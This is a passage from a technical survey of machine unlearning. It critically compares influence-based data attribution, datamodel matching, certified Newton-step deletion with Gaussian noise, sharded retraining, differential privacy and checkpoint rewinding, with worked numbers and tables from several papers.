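The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20% of the training set. They attribute this to linearization error, which grows with the size of the deletion. The four-step example has the same error on a small scale. Rerunning those steps with the weight of the 10 set to zero changes the result by −1.57, so even the exact derivative underestimates the change by about a sixth.

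The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights barely change the derivative. Doubling a small change in weight should then roughly double its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the derivative then does not account for anything the model learned during those steps.

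### Many outputs and long runs

Each output needs its own backward pass, which in practice takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a single CIFAR-10 test image, this took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much faster than the existing methods. A thousand images would take as much computation as training the model thousands of times, while the computation needed by the existing methods hardly grows with the number of images.

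*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by combining outputs. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure the influence of every training example on any weighted sum of outputs. The method picks a limited number of informative sums and uses the results to estimate each example's influence on each output. The table gives the average linear datamodeling score for 500 outputs after random removals of 1% of the training data, using the version of the method designed to maximise that score.

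| Backward passes | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, from scratch | 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

These scores are higher than those of the alternatives with the same number of passes, but cutting the passes by 80% roughly halves the score. That may be enough for exploring a dataset, but it loses most of the accuracy that made MAGIC attractive for deletion.

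The exact results also depend heavily on the training procedure. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, the exact score fell to 0.78 for the ResNet-9 but stayed above 0.99 for the fine-tuned language model. A good result for fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence about training from scratch.

Long training runs are harder still. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch on a mixture of web text and synthetic problems. For a model with 86 million parameters, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each backward step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% growth multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³, and 32-bit arithmetic overflows at around 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the influence scores were not finite numbers. Capping the gradient's size made all the scores finite but not accurate. In two runs, the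 linear datamodeling scores were 0.17 and 0.22, which are indistinguishable from chance with only 12 removals each.

Short stretches of training gave much better results. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters, trained each for another 100 steps, and differentiated only those steps. The median score was at least 0.99 at three checkpoints and at least 0.86 at the fourth. In the smaller model, the score fell to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, but they also used smaller minibatches for the longer stretches, so length may not be the only cause.

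Accurate rankings did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the minibatch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. A developer therefore has to compute influence scores on the run that produced the released model, which requires that run's exact data order, settings and checkpoints.

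### What an exact derivative leaves uncertified

Even an exact derivative describes only the effect of a small change in weight, so computing it more accurately cannot move the prediction for the red-tagged pair from −0.45 to −9.52.

Tests on random subsets are unlikely to reveal such errors. If each subset leaves out 1% of the data, the chance that it leaves out both copies of a particular pair is about one in 10,000. Chen and colleagues used 300 subsets for each removal rate, which would give about a 3% chance of testing that pair's removal at least once. A person's records differ from a random subset because they share a face, a name or a writing style. A method could therefore score 0.96 on random subsets and still have a large error for that person's records.

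The arithmetic models provide an example of removing a chosen set. Worked solutions were among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks of text, and their average influence score was near zero. Lee and colleagues then continued training from an early checkpoint without any worked solutions. These models solved none of the 200 test problems, whereas models that lost the same amount of randomly chosen text solved 148 on average. The influence scores came from 100 training steps and the deletion lasted much longer, so this did not directly test the predictions. The worked solutions also shared the format of the test problems. Even so, an assessor would have been wrong to conclude from the near-zero average that the worked solutions hardly mattered.

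Another gap is that each backward pass covers only one number, chosen in advance. A developer can choose a few hundred test inputs, but an observer can query the model with anything, including the deleted photograph or a slightly altered copy. An observer with the weights can also inspect quantities that are not outputs. An (ε, δ) certificate has to cover all of these queries and quantities.

The derivative also doesn't cover data that the model saw before the earliest training step the backward pass reaches. For Gemma-2B, this excludes all the pretraining data. If someone's essay was in both the pretraining and fine-tuning data, MAGIC can predict only the effect of removing it from the fine-tuning data. The few hundred initial steps in the smoothness workaround cause a similar gap. If an example appears both during and after those steps, MAGIC measures the influence of only its later appearances.

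### Fine-tuning towards predicted outputs

MAGIC predicts how a retrained model would behave but does not produce that model. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) presents datamodel matching, a method that uses such predictions to edit the trained model.

It addresses a weakness of simpler methods. Many of them train the model to do worse on the deleted examples, but it is difficult to know when to stop. A model retrained without those examples might still classify a deleted photograph of a cat correctly, because it learned from many similar cats, but do much worse on an unusual one. Without knowing the retrained model's loss on each image, a developer will stop too early for some and too late for others.

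Georgiev and colleagues first tested the case where the developer knows the retrained model's outputs. They retrained models from scratch without the forget set, recorded their outputs, and fine-tuned the original model to match those outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retained set. This worked well, even on images outside the sample, and the fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of retraining. However, the procedure isn't useful in practice because it requires a retrained model, which the developer could use instead.

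Datamodel matching therefore replaces the retrained outputs with predicted ones. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data. For each input x, a regression then estimates how much each training example i adds to the output, which gives a coefficient βᵢ(x). The target for fine-tuning is the original model's output minus the coefficients of the deleted examples:

target(x) = f(x) − Σ_{i∈S} βᵢ(x).

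This is still a sum, but it can handle duplicates better than a sum of influence estimates. Suppose each red-tagged 10 appears independently in half of the subsets. Adding one copy raises w by 9.09 if the other is absent and by 0.43 if it is present, so its average effect is 4.76. Two such coefficients add up to 9.52, which is how much w falls when both copies are removed. But the predicted drop for removing only one copy is then 4.76, when the correct value is 0.43. A linear prediction cannot be right in both cases, so the developer has to decide which kind of deletion it should describe.

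Georgiev and colleagues tested datamodel matching by comparing 100 edited models with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. For each image, they measured the distance between the two output distributions. Datamodel matching came close to full retraining, while several earlier methods often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. The largest remaining differences were on a minority of retained and unseen images.

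The tests included both random and chosen forget sets. In one experiment, the researchers kept only each example's effect on the model's output for that same example and discarded its effects on others. This made no difference for random sets but worsened predictions for a chosen set, whose members affect one another.

The reported savings leave out the computation for the regression, which the researchers treat as a one-time step. They tried the regression with between 1,000 and 40,000 trained models. Even training 1,000 models takes about as much computation as retraining from scratch for hundreds of deletion requests. A faster attribution method called TRAK needed a thousandth of the computation and gave less accurate but still useful results.

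Datamodel matching is stronger evidence for the behaviour claim than an influence estimate alone, because the researchers compared whole distributions of models and used realistic forget sets. It is still not a certificate, because they compared one output at a time and did not compare the weights, which started from a model trained on the deleted data. The targets also depend on the deleted examples through their coefficients, so any prediction error could reveal something about those examples, just as the influence estimate of 2.8 revealed the deleted 10.

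### Changing the training images instead

Another idea is to use the influence estimate to alter the training data. The estimate gives a direction in which the weights should move. A developer can calculate small pixel changes to training images that would make a training step move the weights in roughly that direction, and then fine-tune on the altered images. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, using a method originally designed to improve ordinary training.

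There are reasons to doubt it even before any experiment. Pixel changes can produce only some of the possible weight changes, the derivation covers only a single small training step, and every error in the influence estimate carries over.

Wu and colleagues deleted 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10 and compared each edited ResNet-18 with a model retrained without them. The table gives results for one seed. SalUn updates only the weights most closely tied to the deleted images, and AMUN fine-tunes on altered copies of those images with deliberately wrong labels. The last column averages the differences from the retrained model in accuracy and in a membership inference score, which measures how easily a test can guess that an image was in the training data.

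| Model | Accuracy on deleted images | Accuracy on test images | Average difference from retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.58% | 94.39% | 0 |
| SalUn | 99.04% | 94.27% | 1.75 |
| AMUN | 99.72% | 93.47% | 3.94 |
| Best influence-derived perturbation | 100% | 94.53% | 4.37 |

The retrained model classifies most of the deleted images correctly because they are like any other images it hasn't seen, so low accuracy on deleted data is a poor goal. Training the model to do worse on those images lowered accuracy on them to about 20%, but accuracy on the test images fell just as far. The perturbation method kept the model useful, but the model's predictions on every deleted image remained certain, even though the researchers chose the method's best result after seeing all the outcomes.

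They repeated the comparison with three seeds and set the criteria for success in advance. The perturbations failed as a way to delete data in all three runs. In two of them, the edited model was further from the retrained model than one given the same fine-tuning without perturbations. Using the perturbations to preserve accuracy while another method did the forgetting met the criteria in one of three runs. Using them as a starting point for AMUN's altered images never met the criteria, and computing the perturbations added about a minute to each run.

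These results concern random deletions and one way of using influence estimates, so they do not rule out other ways. But they make it hard to accept a deletion claim only because the edit moves the model in a direction that influence theory recommends.

Part of the trouble was in the software. Wu and colleagues found that the public code calculated pixel changes for randomly cropped and flipped images, then applied them to the originals, so a change meant for one part of a picture could land on another. They corrected this before the final tests. The method was also supposed to alter the labels, but the changes were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them away, and the model trained on the original labels.

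## Turning an influence estimate into a certificate

Noise can hide the error that an edit leaves behind only if the developer knows how large that error could be. The usual recipe for a certificate is:

1. Move the finished weights towards the retrained ones with an influence estimate or, more often, a Newton step on the retained data.
2. Prove that the edited weights lie within some distance Δ of the retrained weights, whatever the forget set.
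3. Add independent Gaussian noise to every weight, with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

An observer who sees the result has to decide which of two bell-shaped distributions it came from. Both have width σ and their centres are at most Δ apart, so they overlap almost completely when σ is much larger than Δ. The reference procedure is therefore retraining followed by the same noise, because an observer could identify a retrained model that had none.

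Suppose the numbers in a dataset are known to lie between 0 and 10. After one deletion, the influence estimate of the mean differs from the true value by at most Δ = 10/N². With five numbers, Δ is 0.4, and a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ needs noise of about 1.9, which would make the mean nearly useless. With 1,000 numbers, Δ is 0.00001 and the noise is about 0.00005. If the numbers had no limit, one extreme value could make the error arbitrarily large, so there would be no Δ on which to base a certificate.

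### Why the recipe works for regularised linear models

Guo and colleagues developed a version of this recipe for linear classifiers trained with weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² in the average loss. Unlike damping, this penalty doesn't pull the edit away from its target, because the retrained model minimises the same penalised loss.

Their proof bounds the gradient that remains after the edit. Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1 and every example's loss gradient has length at most B. Let γ limit how fast the second derivative of the loss can change. For the sum of the losses over the retained examples, the argument runs as follows:

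- The deleted example and its share of the penalty pull on the weights with a force of at most 2B.
- The penalty gives the retained loss a curvature of at least λ(N − 1) in every direction, so the Newton step has length at most 2B/(λ(N − 1)).
- Along a step of that length, the Hessian changes by at most γ(N − 1) times the length. The Newton step ignores this change, so the gradient it leaves behind is at most the change in the Hessian times the length of the step.

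Multiplying these out gives

‖∇L(θ⁻)‖ ≤ 4γB² / (λ²(N − 1)),

where θ⁻ is the edited model and L is the retained loss. At the exact retrained optimum this gradient would be zero. Dividing the bound by the curvature λ(N − 1) turns it into a bound on distance.

For logistic regression, B = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(N − 1)). With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the leftover gradient is at most 0.01. The edited weights are then within 0.000001 of the retrained ones, although the Newton step may have moved them by as much as 0.0002.

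Guo and colleagues put the noise into the training loss instead of the weights. Before training, the developer draws a random vector b and adds bᵀθ to the loss. After a deletion, the edited weights exactly minimize the loss on the remaining data for a vector slightly different from the b that the developer drew. An observer who doesn't know b cannot tell the imperfect edit from a perfect retraining with that other vector, if both vectors were about equally likely to be drawn.

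If r is the bound on the leftover gradient, Gaussian noise with standard deviation cr/ε achieves the budget ε with δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). In the example above, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴ require a standard deviation of about 0.044 in each component of b. This noise moves a typical weight by at most about 0.000004. However, the developer has to plan for deletions before training, because a model trained without b has no noise to hide the error.

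Errors accumulate over deletions. The bound grows in proportion to the number of examples deleted if the developer deletes them one at a time, but in proportion to m² if the developer deletes m examples in a single Newton step, because that step uses one Hessian for all of them. In the same worked example, the noise for 1,000 deletions could move a typical weight by about 0.004 if the developer deletes one at a time, but by about 4 if the developer deletes them all at once.

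These worst-case figures are pessimistic. Guo and colleagues also derived a bound that the developer can compute from the actual data and update. For a classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, this bound was several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case bound, but still far above the true leftover gradient. The developer keeps a running total of these bounds and retrains from scratch when it exceeds what the noise can mask. Removing oddly shaped digits added the most to the total because it moved the weights furthest.

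A linear classifier trained on a million scene photographs, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, could handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining. Its accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary classifier. A deletion took 0.48 seconds, and retraining took 124 seconds. This is a real certificate that allows a useful number of deletions, but it covers only the linear classifier. The classifier's inputs were features computed by a deep network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate does not cover the influence of those images.

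If the private data also trained the feature network, Guo and colleagues train that network with differential privacy and add its privacy budget to the classifier's. On photographs of house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1 and an allowance of ten deletions, this gave 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained with differential privacy throughout. The guarantee for the deep layers comes from private training, since the Newton step certifies only the last layer. Guo and colleagues also state that their method does not support nonconvex losses.

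### How many examples a convex certificate can cover

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, moved the noise from training to deletion. They compare the model after deletion with the result of running the same deletion procedure, with an empty request, on a model retrained without the deleted data. Both outputs therefore contain noise, and the original training needs none. The procedure uses a stored summary of the data whose size does not grow with the dataset, so the developer does not have to keep the training set to handle deletion requests.

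They asked how many examples a developer can delete before the model's loss on new data suffers. For a convex model with d parameters trained on N examples, they found that the number is at least about N/d^(1/4), whereas differentially private training guarantees only about N/√d. With a million examples and a million parameters, that is roughly 32,000 deletions instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

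The difference arises because a Newton step's error depends on the square of the distance it must cover. Suppose the average loss has curvature at least K everywhere, its Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance, and no example's gradient is longer than B. Deleting m examples then moves the optimum by at most Bm/(K(N − m)), and the Newton step misses the new optimum by at most M/(2K) times the square of that distance. Δ therefore grows as (m/N)².

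Noise of size σ on each of the d weights has a total length of about σ√d. Since σ scales with (m/N)², the noise stays harmless while √d(m/N)² is small, which limits m to about N/d^(1/4). Differentially private training cannot use the deletion request to correct the model, so its noise has to hide the whole movement of the optimum. That movement is proportional to m/N, so the limit falls to about N/√d.

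A model can have a certificate and still perform poorly. Sekhari and colleagues give the example of estimating the mean of fair coin flips, recorded as 0s and 1s. If only people whose flips were 1s ask for deletion, even perfect retraining produces an estimate that is too low. They prove that for some problems no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data without harming performance on new data.

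All this depends on K staying well above zero as the model grows. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* points out that this condition fails even for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay, when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples. One example's loss curves in only one direction. In the others, the only curvature comes from that example's share of the weight decay penalty, which is proportional to 1/N. If K shrinks as 1/N, the bound above grows with the dataset instead of shrinking.

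The researchers therefore replaced the worst-case conditions with statistical ones. They assume independent examples from a well-behaved distribution, a generalised linear model and a strongly convex penalty. Under these conditions, they prove that if the number of deletions grows more slowly than N^(1/4), one Newton step followed by Gaussian noise achieves certification and the damage to predictions on new data tends to zero. For a million examples, N^(1/4) is about 32, a thousandth of the earlier figure.

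*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, from earlier in 2025, had concluded that one Newton step is not enough. The two results differ because the earlier paper used Laplace noise, which can achieve δ = 0 but has a typical length proportional to d, while the typical length of Gaussian noise is proportional to √d. In simulations with 500 to 5,000 parameters and equally many examples, the error that Gaussian noise caused on new data fell roughly as 1/√d, while the error with Laplace noise did not fall.

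Another limitation of the high-dimensional result is that its guarantee holds for most datasets the assumed distribution could produce, whereas the standard definition covers every dataset. A dataset with a few extreme records might be an exception, and those records need protection most.

### Extending the recipe to deep networks

These proofs depend on weight decay because it guarantees some curvature in every direction. Developers of deep networks also use weight decay, but far too little to cancel the negative curvature that Schioppa and colleagues measured. Enough weight decay to cancel it would prevent the network from fitting its data.

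Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to do without convexity. They made two changes to the recipe:

- **A limit on the weights.** Both the original and the retrained network must keep their weight vector within a length C. After each training step, the developer pulls any longer vector back to the limit. They chose C = 10 for a small network on MNIST and C = 20 for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.
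- **Damping in the edit.** They damp the Newton step, and the theorem requires the damping λ to exceed the Hessian's norm, its largest curvature in absolute value.

They also assume two smoothness constants. L limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, and M limits how fast the Hessian can change.

Let D be the distance between the original and the retrained weights, and λmin the smallest curvature of the retained loss at the original weights. The damped Newton step then misses the retrained weights by at most

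(λD + MD²/2) / (λ + λmin).

The term MD²/2 is the usual error from a changing Hessian. The term λD arises because damping holds the edit back, while nothing holds back retraining. In a convex model, D is small when the forget set is small. Without convexity, Zhang and colleagues have no such guarantee, so they use the largest value that the weight limit allows, which is 2C. This gives

Δ = 2C(MC + λ) / (λ + λmin).

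Any two permitted models are at most 2C apart, so the unedited model is within 2C of the retrained one before any Newton step. A network with every weight set to zero is closer still, within C of every permitted model. If λmin is zero or negative, the theorem's bound is at least 2C, because the denominator is at most λ and the bracket in the numerator is at least λ. A positive λmin must exceed MC for the bound to fall below 2C. When the bound is 2C or more, the theorem gives no evidence that the edit brought the model closer to the retrained one.

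As the damping λ grows, the bound falls towards 2C, but the update shrinks to nothing, so the bound is tightest when the developer has hardly edited the model. The bound also doesn't depend on the forget set, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so it is the same whether the developer deletes one image or half the dataset.

Their measurements on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. The table gives the calculated bound and the actual distance between the edited and retrained weights.

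| Damping λ | Bound on the distance | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.51 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.18 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.17 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.17 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.17 |

With C = 20, the floor of 2C is 40, and every bound in the table is above it. The bound falls from 35,078 to 43.8, but the actual distance hardly changes. At λ = 10,000, the update is at most about a ten-thousandth of the gradient, so the model in the last row is almost unedited. The edits with less damping ended no closer to the retrained weights, and the undamped edit ended slightly further away.

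A distance of 26 is also about what one would expect between unrelated networks, since two weight vectors of length 20 at right angles are 28 apart. Most of the distance may therefore come from the different random choices in the two training runs, and one would not expect a Newton step for 1,000 deleted images to undo those.

A later version of the work corrects a mistake, which makes the bound even looser. Zhang and colleagues approximate the inverse Hessian with LiSSA and add a term for the approximation error. They had misread the notation in the theorem that supplies this term and left out a factor of λ + L. The figures in the table fit the uncorrected formula. With the constants they list for this experiment, the corrected bound at λ = 10,000 is more than 680. Zhang and colleagues say the correction doesn't affect their conclusions. The noise calculation below uses the more favourable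 figure of 43.8.

### How much noise the bound requires

With Δ = 43.8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula gives noise of about 212 per weight at ε = 1. In a network with a million weights, a length limit of 20 keeps a typical weight at or below 0.02. The noise would be about 10,000 times larger and would erase everything the network had learned.

A looser budget allows less noise, but the standard formula's proof applies only when ε is below 1. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, give a condition that is exact for every ε:

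Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. Solving this for σ with the same Δ and δ gives the last column below.

| ε | Noise per weight, standard formula | Noise per weight, exact condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 163 |
| 10 | 21 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

The standard formula gives more noise than necessary at ε = 1 but far too little at large ε. Balle and Wang prove that, for practical values of δ, the noise must be at least Δ/√(2ε), so it falls much more slowly with ε than the formula's 1/ε. Even at ε = 5,000, the required noise is over 20 times the size of a typical weight in the million-weight network.

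Zhang and colleagues instead first chose noise small enough to keep the network accurate, then calculated the budget it could support. In an appendix, they report noise of 0.01 for the MNIST network and 0.001 for the other two, with ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1. Even a δ of 0.1 is far too large for a useful certificate, and at δ = 1 the certificate's inequalities hold for any two procedures.

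Those values of ε are also too low. For the MNIST network, the standard formula with Δ = 2C gives ε of about 4,500 at δ = 0.1, in line with the reported range. But Balle and Wang's lower limit on the noise implies that ε must be at least Δ²/(2σ²). The next table applies this bound to the noise Zhang and colleagues used. It sets λmin to zero, the value they list, and uses the smallest Δ their theorem could then give.

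| Network and data | Smallest Δ | Noise used | Smallest ε for any δ well below ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 20 | 0.01 | 2 million |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 0.001 | 800 million |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 40 | 0.001 | 800 million |

An observer can be right almost every time even at ε = 10, so a budget of two million offers no useful protection.

Proving a tighter bound would not fix this. Even if Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance on CIFAR-10 is exactly the measured 26.2, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would still need noise of about 98 per weight. Getting that certificate with the noise they used would require edited weights within about 0.0003 of the retrained ones.

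Certification may still be possible when the weights are far apart. Two runs of retraining from scratch may end up equally far apart, but they come from the same distribution, so an observer can't tell which is which and ε = 0. The recipe doesn't account for this because it assumes retraining always reaches a single known point, so all its protection comes from the added noise. That assumption is accurate for a strongly convex loss but discards most of the randomness in training a deep network.

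### The constants, the results and the authors' defence

The budget calculation also depends on L, M and λmin, which are very hard to determine for a deep network. Zhang and colleagues treated them as hyperparameters, which the developer chooses, and used L = 1, M = 1 and λmin = 0. These values conflict with their estimate that the Hessian's norm is about 12 for the MNIST network, because the norm can't exceed 1 if the gradient changes by at most 1 per unit of distance.

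The same estimate is a problem for the damping. Their experiment on that network used λ = 1, although the theorem requires λ to exceed the Hessian's norm. They argue that a smaller λ still gives a valid, looser bound, because the calculated bound grows as λ falls. That argument holds only if λ + λmin is positive, where λmin is the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue. If λmin were −5 and λ were 1, the damped Hessian would still have negative curvature, and the formula would give a meaningless negative distance.

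They defend their choice of constants by saying that the certificate holds whatever values they pick, though the calculated budget may be imprecise. This is true in that any amount of Gaussian noise gives some finite ε when the distance has a limit. But if the constants are guesses, the calculated ε is also a guess, and an assessor needs to know its value because a certificate at ε = 800 million and one at ε = 1 differ only in that number.

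Their stronger defence is the empirical argument that the method removes more information than other approximate methods, even with a loose budget, and runs more than ten times faster than retraining. They deleted 1,000 random images from each dataset and averaged the results over three seeds. The table gives F1 scores on the deleted images. These scores equal accuracy when each image has one label.

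| Network and data | Before deletion | After certified unlearning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 98.30 | 97.60 | 97.20 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 87.97 | 87.83 | 82.67 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 94.53 | 93.73 | 93.13 |

On MNIST and SVHN, the edit closed more than half of the gap to the retrained model, though those gaps were small and the scores varied by up to a point between seeds. CIFAR-10 is more informative because retraining made a larger difference. The score fell by 5.30 points after retraining but by 0.14 after the edit. The retrained network scored about the same on the deleted images as on test images (82.67 and 82.39), while the edited network scored almost five points higher on the deleted images. The edited network's scores varied by more than three points between seeds, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but there is little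 sign that the edit closed it.

Other measures favour Zhang and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, a membership inference attack was slightly less accurate against the edited network than against the retrained one. The edited network also took 25 epochs to relearn the deleted images, compared with 17 for the retrained network. These results justify studying the method further, but they measure behaviour on chosen tests, and a developer could collect them for an edit that has no certificate.

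Their claim to have extended certified unlearning beyond convex losses is fair as a description of the theorem's form. They also acknowledge that the bound needs tightening and that practical budgets cannot be very small if the network is to stay useful. But a reader could easily take "certified" to mean the kind of protection that Guo and colleagues achieved at ε = 1.

### Deletions that are not random

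Zhang and colleagues deleted random images, but real deletion requests tend to come in clusters, for example from one country or about one sensitive topic. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026) tested Newton-based methods on deletions that change the make-up of the dataset. They removed biased selections of images and compared each edited network with one retrained on the remaining images.

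On CIFAR-10, a network edited with Zhang and colleagues' method had a test F1 score of 69.15, compared with 78.43 for the retrained network. The gap widened as the deletions became more biased. With random deletions, Zhang and colleagues had found that the edited network scored slightly higher than the retrained one on the test set.

Guo and Cao say that earlier methods assume random deletions. This criticism is fair for the experiments but less so for the certificates, whose definition covers every forget set. The bound of Zhang and colleagues makes no assumption about which examples are deleted. A biased deletion changes the distance between the old optimum and the new one. A single Newton step becomes less accurate as that distance grows, so a valid bound must be larger and requires more noise.

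Their remedy is to take many short Newton steps instead of one long one. Each step stays within a trust region, a small ball around the current weights where the quadratic approximation is reliable. After each step, the method compares the actual fall in the loss with the predicted fall. If the two differ too much, it rejects the step and shrinks the ball. On CIFAR-10, the edited network scored 73.64, which was 3.15 points below its retrained counterpart's 76.79. The two retrained networks differed in quality, which Guo and Cao acknowledge may explain part of the improvement, but their edited network was also 4.5 points better in absolute terms.

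The new bound has a much better form than 2C because it shrinks by a constant factor with every accepted step, so a developer can make it as small as necessary by running the method for longer. This guarantee relies on Guo and Cao's assumption that, after damping, the loss has positive curvature throughout the region the steps cover. Their proof also applies this assumption at the retrained weights, which must therefore lie in the same valley. Retraining from scratch can easily end in a different valley, and more steps would not then eliminate the distance between the two sets of weights.

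The damping causes another mismatch. The steps minimise the retained loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², but the retrained model is defined without this penalty. In the five-number problem with λ = 0.2, the steps would converge to 2.08 after the developer deletes the 10, whereas retraining gives 2.5, and taking more steps would not close the gap. Training both models with the penalty from the start would remove the mismatch, as in Guo and colleagues' linear classifiers, but a deep network would need a penalty large enough to outweigh its negative curvature.

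## Certifying the deletion procedure instead

Newton-step certificates are weak for deep networks because nobody can say which parameters retraining would have produced. Other methods restrict how the developer trains or deletes, so that a proof can compare two procedures step by step. These methods don't rely on influence estimates, but they need more computation, noise or record-keeping.

### Retraining in full or in parts

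Retraining from scratch on the retained set achieves ε = 0 and δ = 0 without any assumption about the loss, but it takes a whole training run.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes sharded retraining to reduce that computation. The developer splits the training data at random into shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each example influences only one model, so only that model needs retraining after a deletion. The developer also trains each model on its shard in slices, saving a checkpoint before adding each slice, so retraining can start from the last checkpoint before the deleted example's slice. The result still has ε = 0, but relative to sharded training without the example, and a vote among small models may be less accurate than one large model.

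Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Deletion was 4.63 times faster than retraining for eight requests on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on house-number photographs. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, deletion was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, which is unsurprising because that many random requests affect about 17 of the 20 shards on average. Top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the drop to about two points, but the guarantee then doesn't cover the data used to pretrain the network.

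If one person's 100 photographs were scattered at random, they would affect nearly every shard. The developer can avoid this by keeping each person's data together. Bourtoule and colleagues also describe a version that groups the examples people are most likely to withdraw.

The exact guarantee holds only if deletion requests don't depend on the model's outputs. Someone who sees the predictions might work out which examples share a shard and use this to choose what to delete. The remaining data would then contain information about the original split. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves deletion guarantees against such requests for a modified version in which the developer draws each shard independently of the others.

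### Training under differential privacy

A developer who trains with differential privacy can answer a deletion request by doing nothing, because the model already hardly depends on any one example. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this as unlearning because every example must still contribute something for the model to learn at all, whereas deletion should leave no contribution. The objection is right if the standard is ε = 0. (ε, δ)-certified unlearning allows a small remaining contribution, and the difficulty there is the size of the forget set.

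If training is (ε, δ)-private for one example, the standard guarantee for k examples is

(kε, k e^(kε) δ).

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues tested differential privacy for this purpose in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025). They used CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, and trained a small three-layer network on features from a frozen ResNet-18. They set ε = 50 for a forget set of 0.5% of the data, or 250 images, which requires ε = 0.2 and a δ of about 10⁻²⁹ for each image. Accuracy never passed 20% in 50 epochs, whereas retraining reached 60% in 34. The developer would lose most of the accuracy, and ε = 50 is still too large to give a useful guarantee. Differential privacy is more reasonable when deletion requests are few and the developer planned for them before training.

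### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, use the fact that a model early in training has had less time to absorb the deleted data. Their procedure is:

1. Train for T steps of gradient descent on all the data. Save the weights from K steps before the end, and add Gaussian noise to the final weights before using the model.
2. When a deletion request arrives, load the saved checkpoint and take K steps on the retained set alone.
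3. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the result.

In the five-number problem, suppose the developer originally took four steps from θ = 0 with a step size of ½, ending at 3.75. With the 10 deleted, four steps from the same start would end at 2.34. Rewinding one, two or three steps of the original run and retaking them without the 10 gives 3.00, 2.63 or 2.44. Rewinding all four gives exactly 2.34 because it repeats the whole run without the 10.

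The gap closes quickly here because every run converges toward the loss's single minimum. Without convexity, two nearby runs can drift apart, so the proof has to bound how fast they do. It assumes that no example's gradient is longer than B and that the loss is smooth, with L again bounding how fast the gradient can change. It also requires full-batch gradient descent with a small constant step size η.

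The proof compares the deletion procedure with retraining from the same initial weights. Before the checkpoint, the m deleted examples can push the runs apart by at most 2ηmB/N at each step, and any existing gap can grow by a factor of about 1 + ηL. After the checkpoint both runs use only retained data, so the pushes stop but the gap can still grow. For a small forget set, the final distance is at most about

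Δ = (2mB/(LN)) × [(1 + ηL)^T − (1 + ηL)^K].

The developer then sets the noise with the usual Gaussian formula. Unlike the 2C bound of Zhang and colleagues, this bound depends on the forget set and shrinks as the dataset grows, but it falls very slowly as K increases. One of the two experiments used hospital records and a network of 136,386 weights. With the constants Mu and Klabjan report for that experiment and about 3,600 training steps, rewinding half the run reduces the bound by only a few per cent, and halving the bound takes a rewind of about 90%. Even after a 99% rewind, a certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would need noise of more than 30 per weight.

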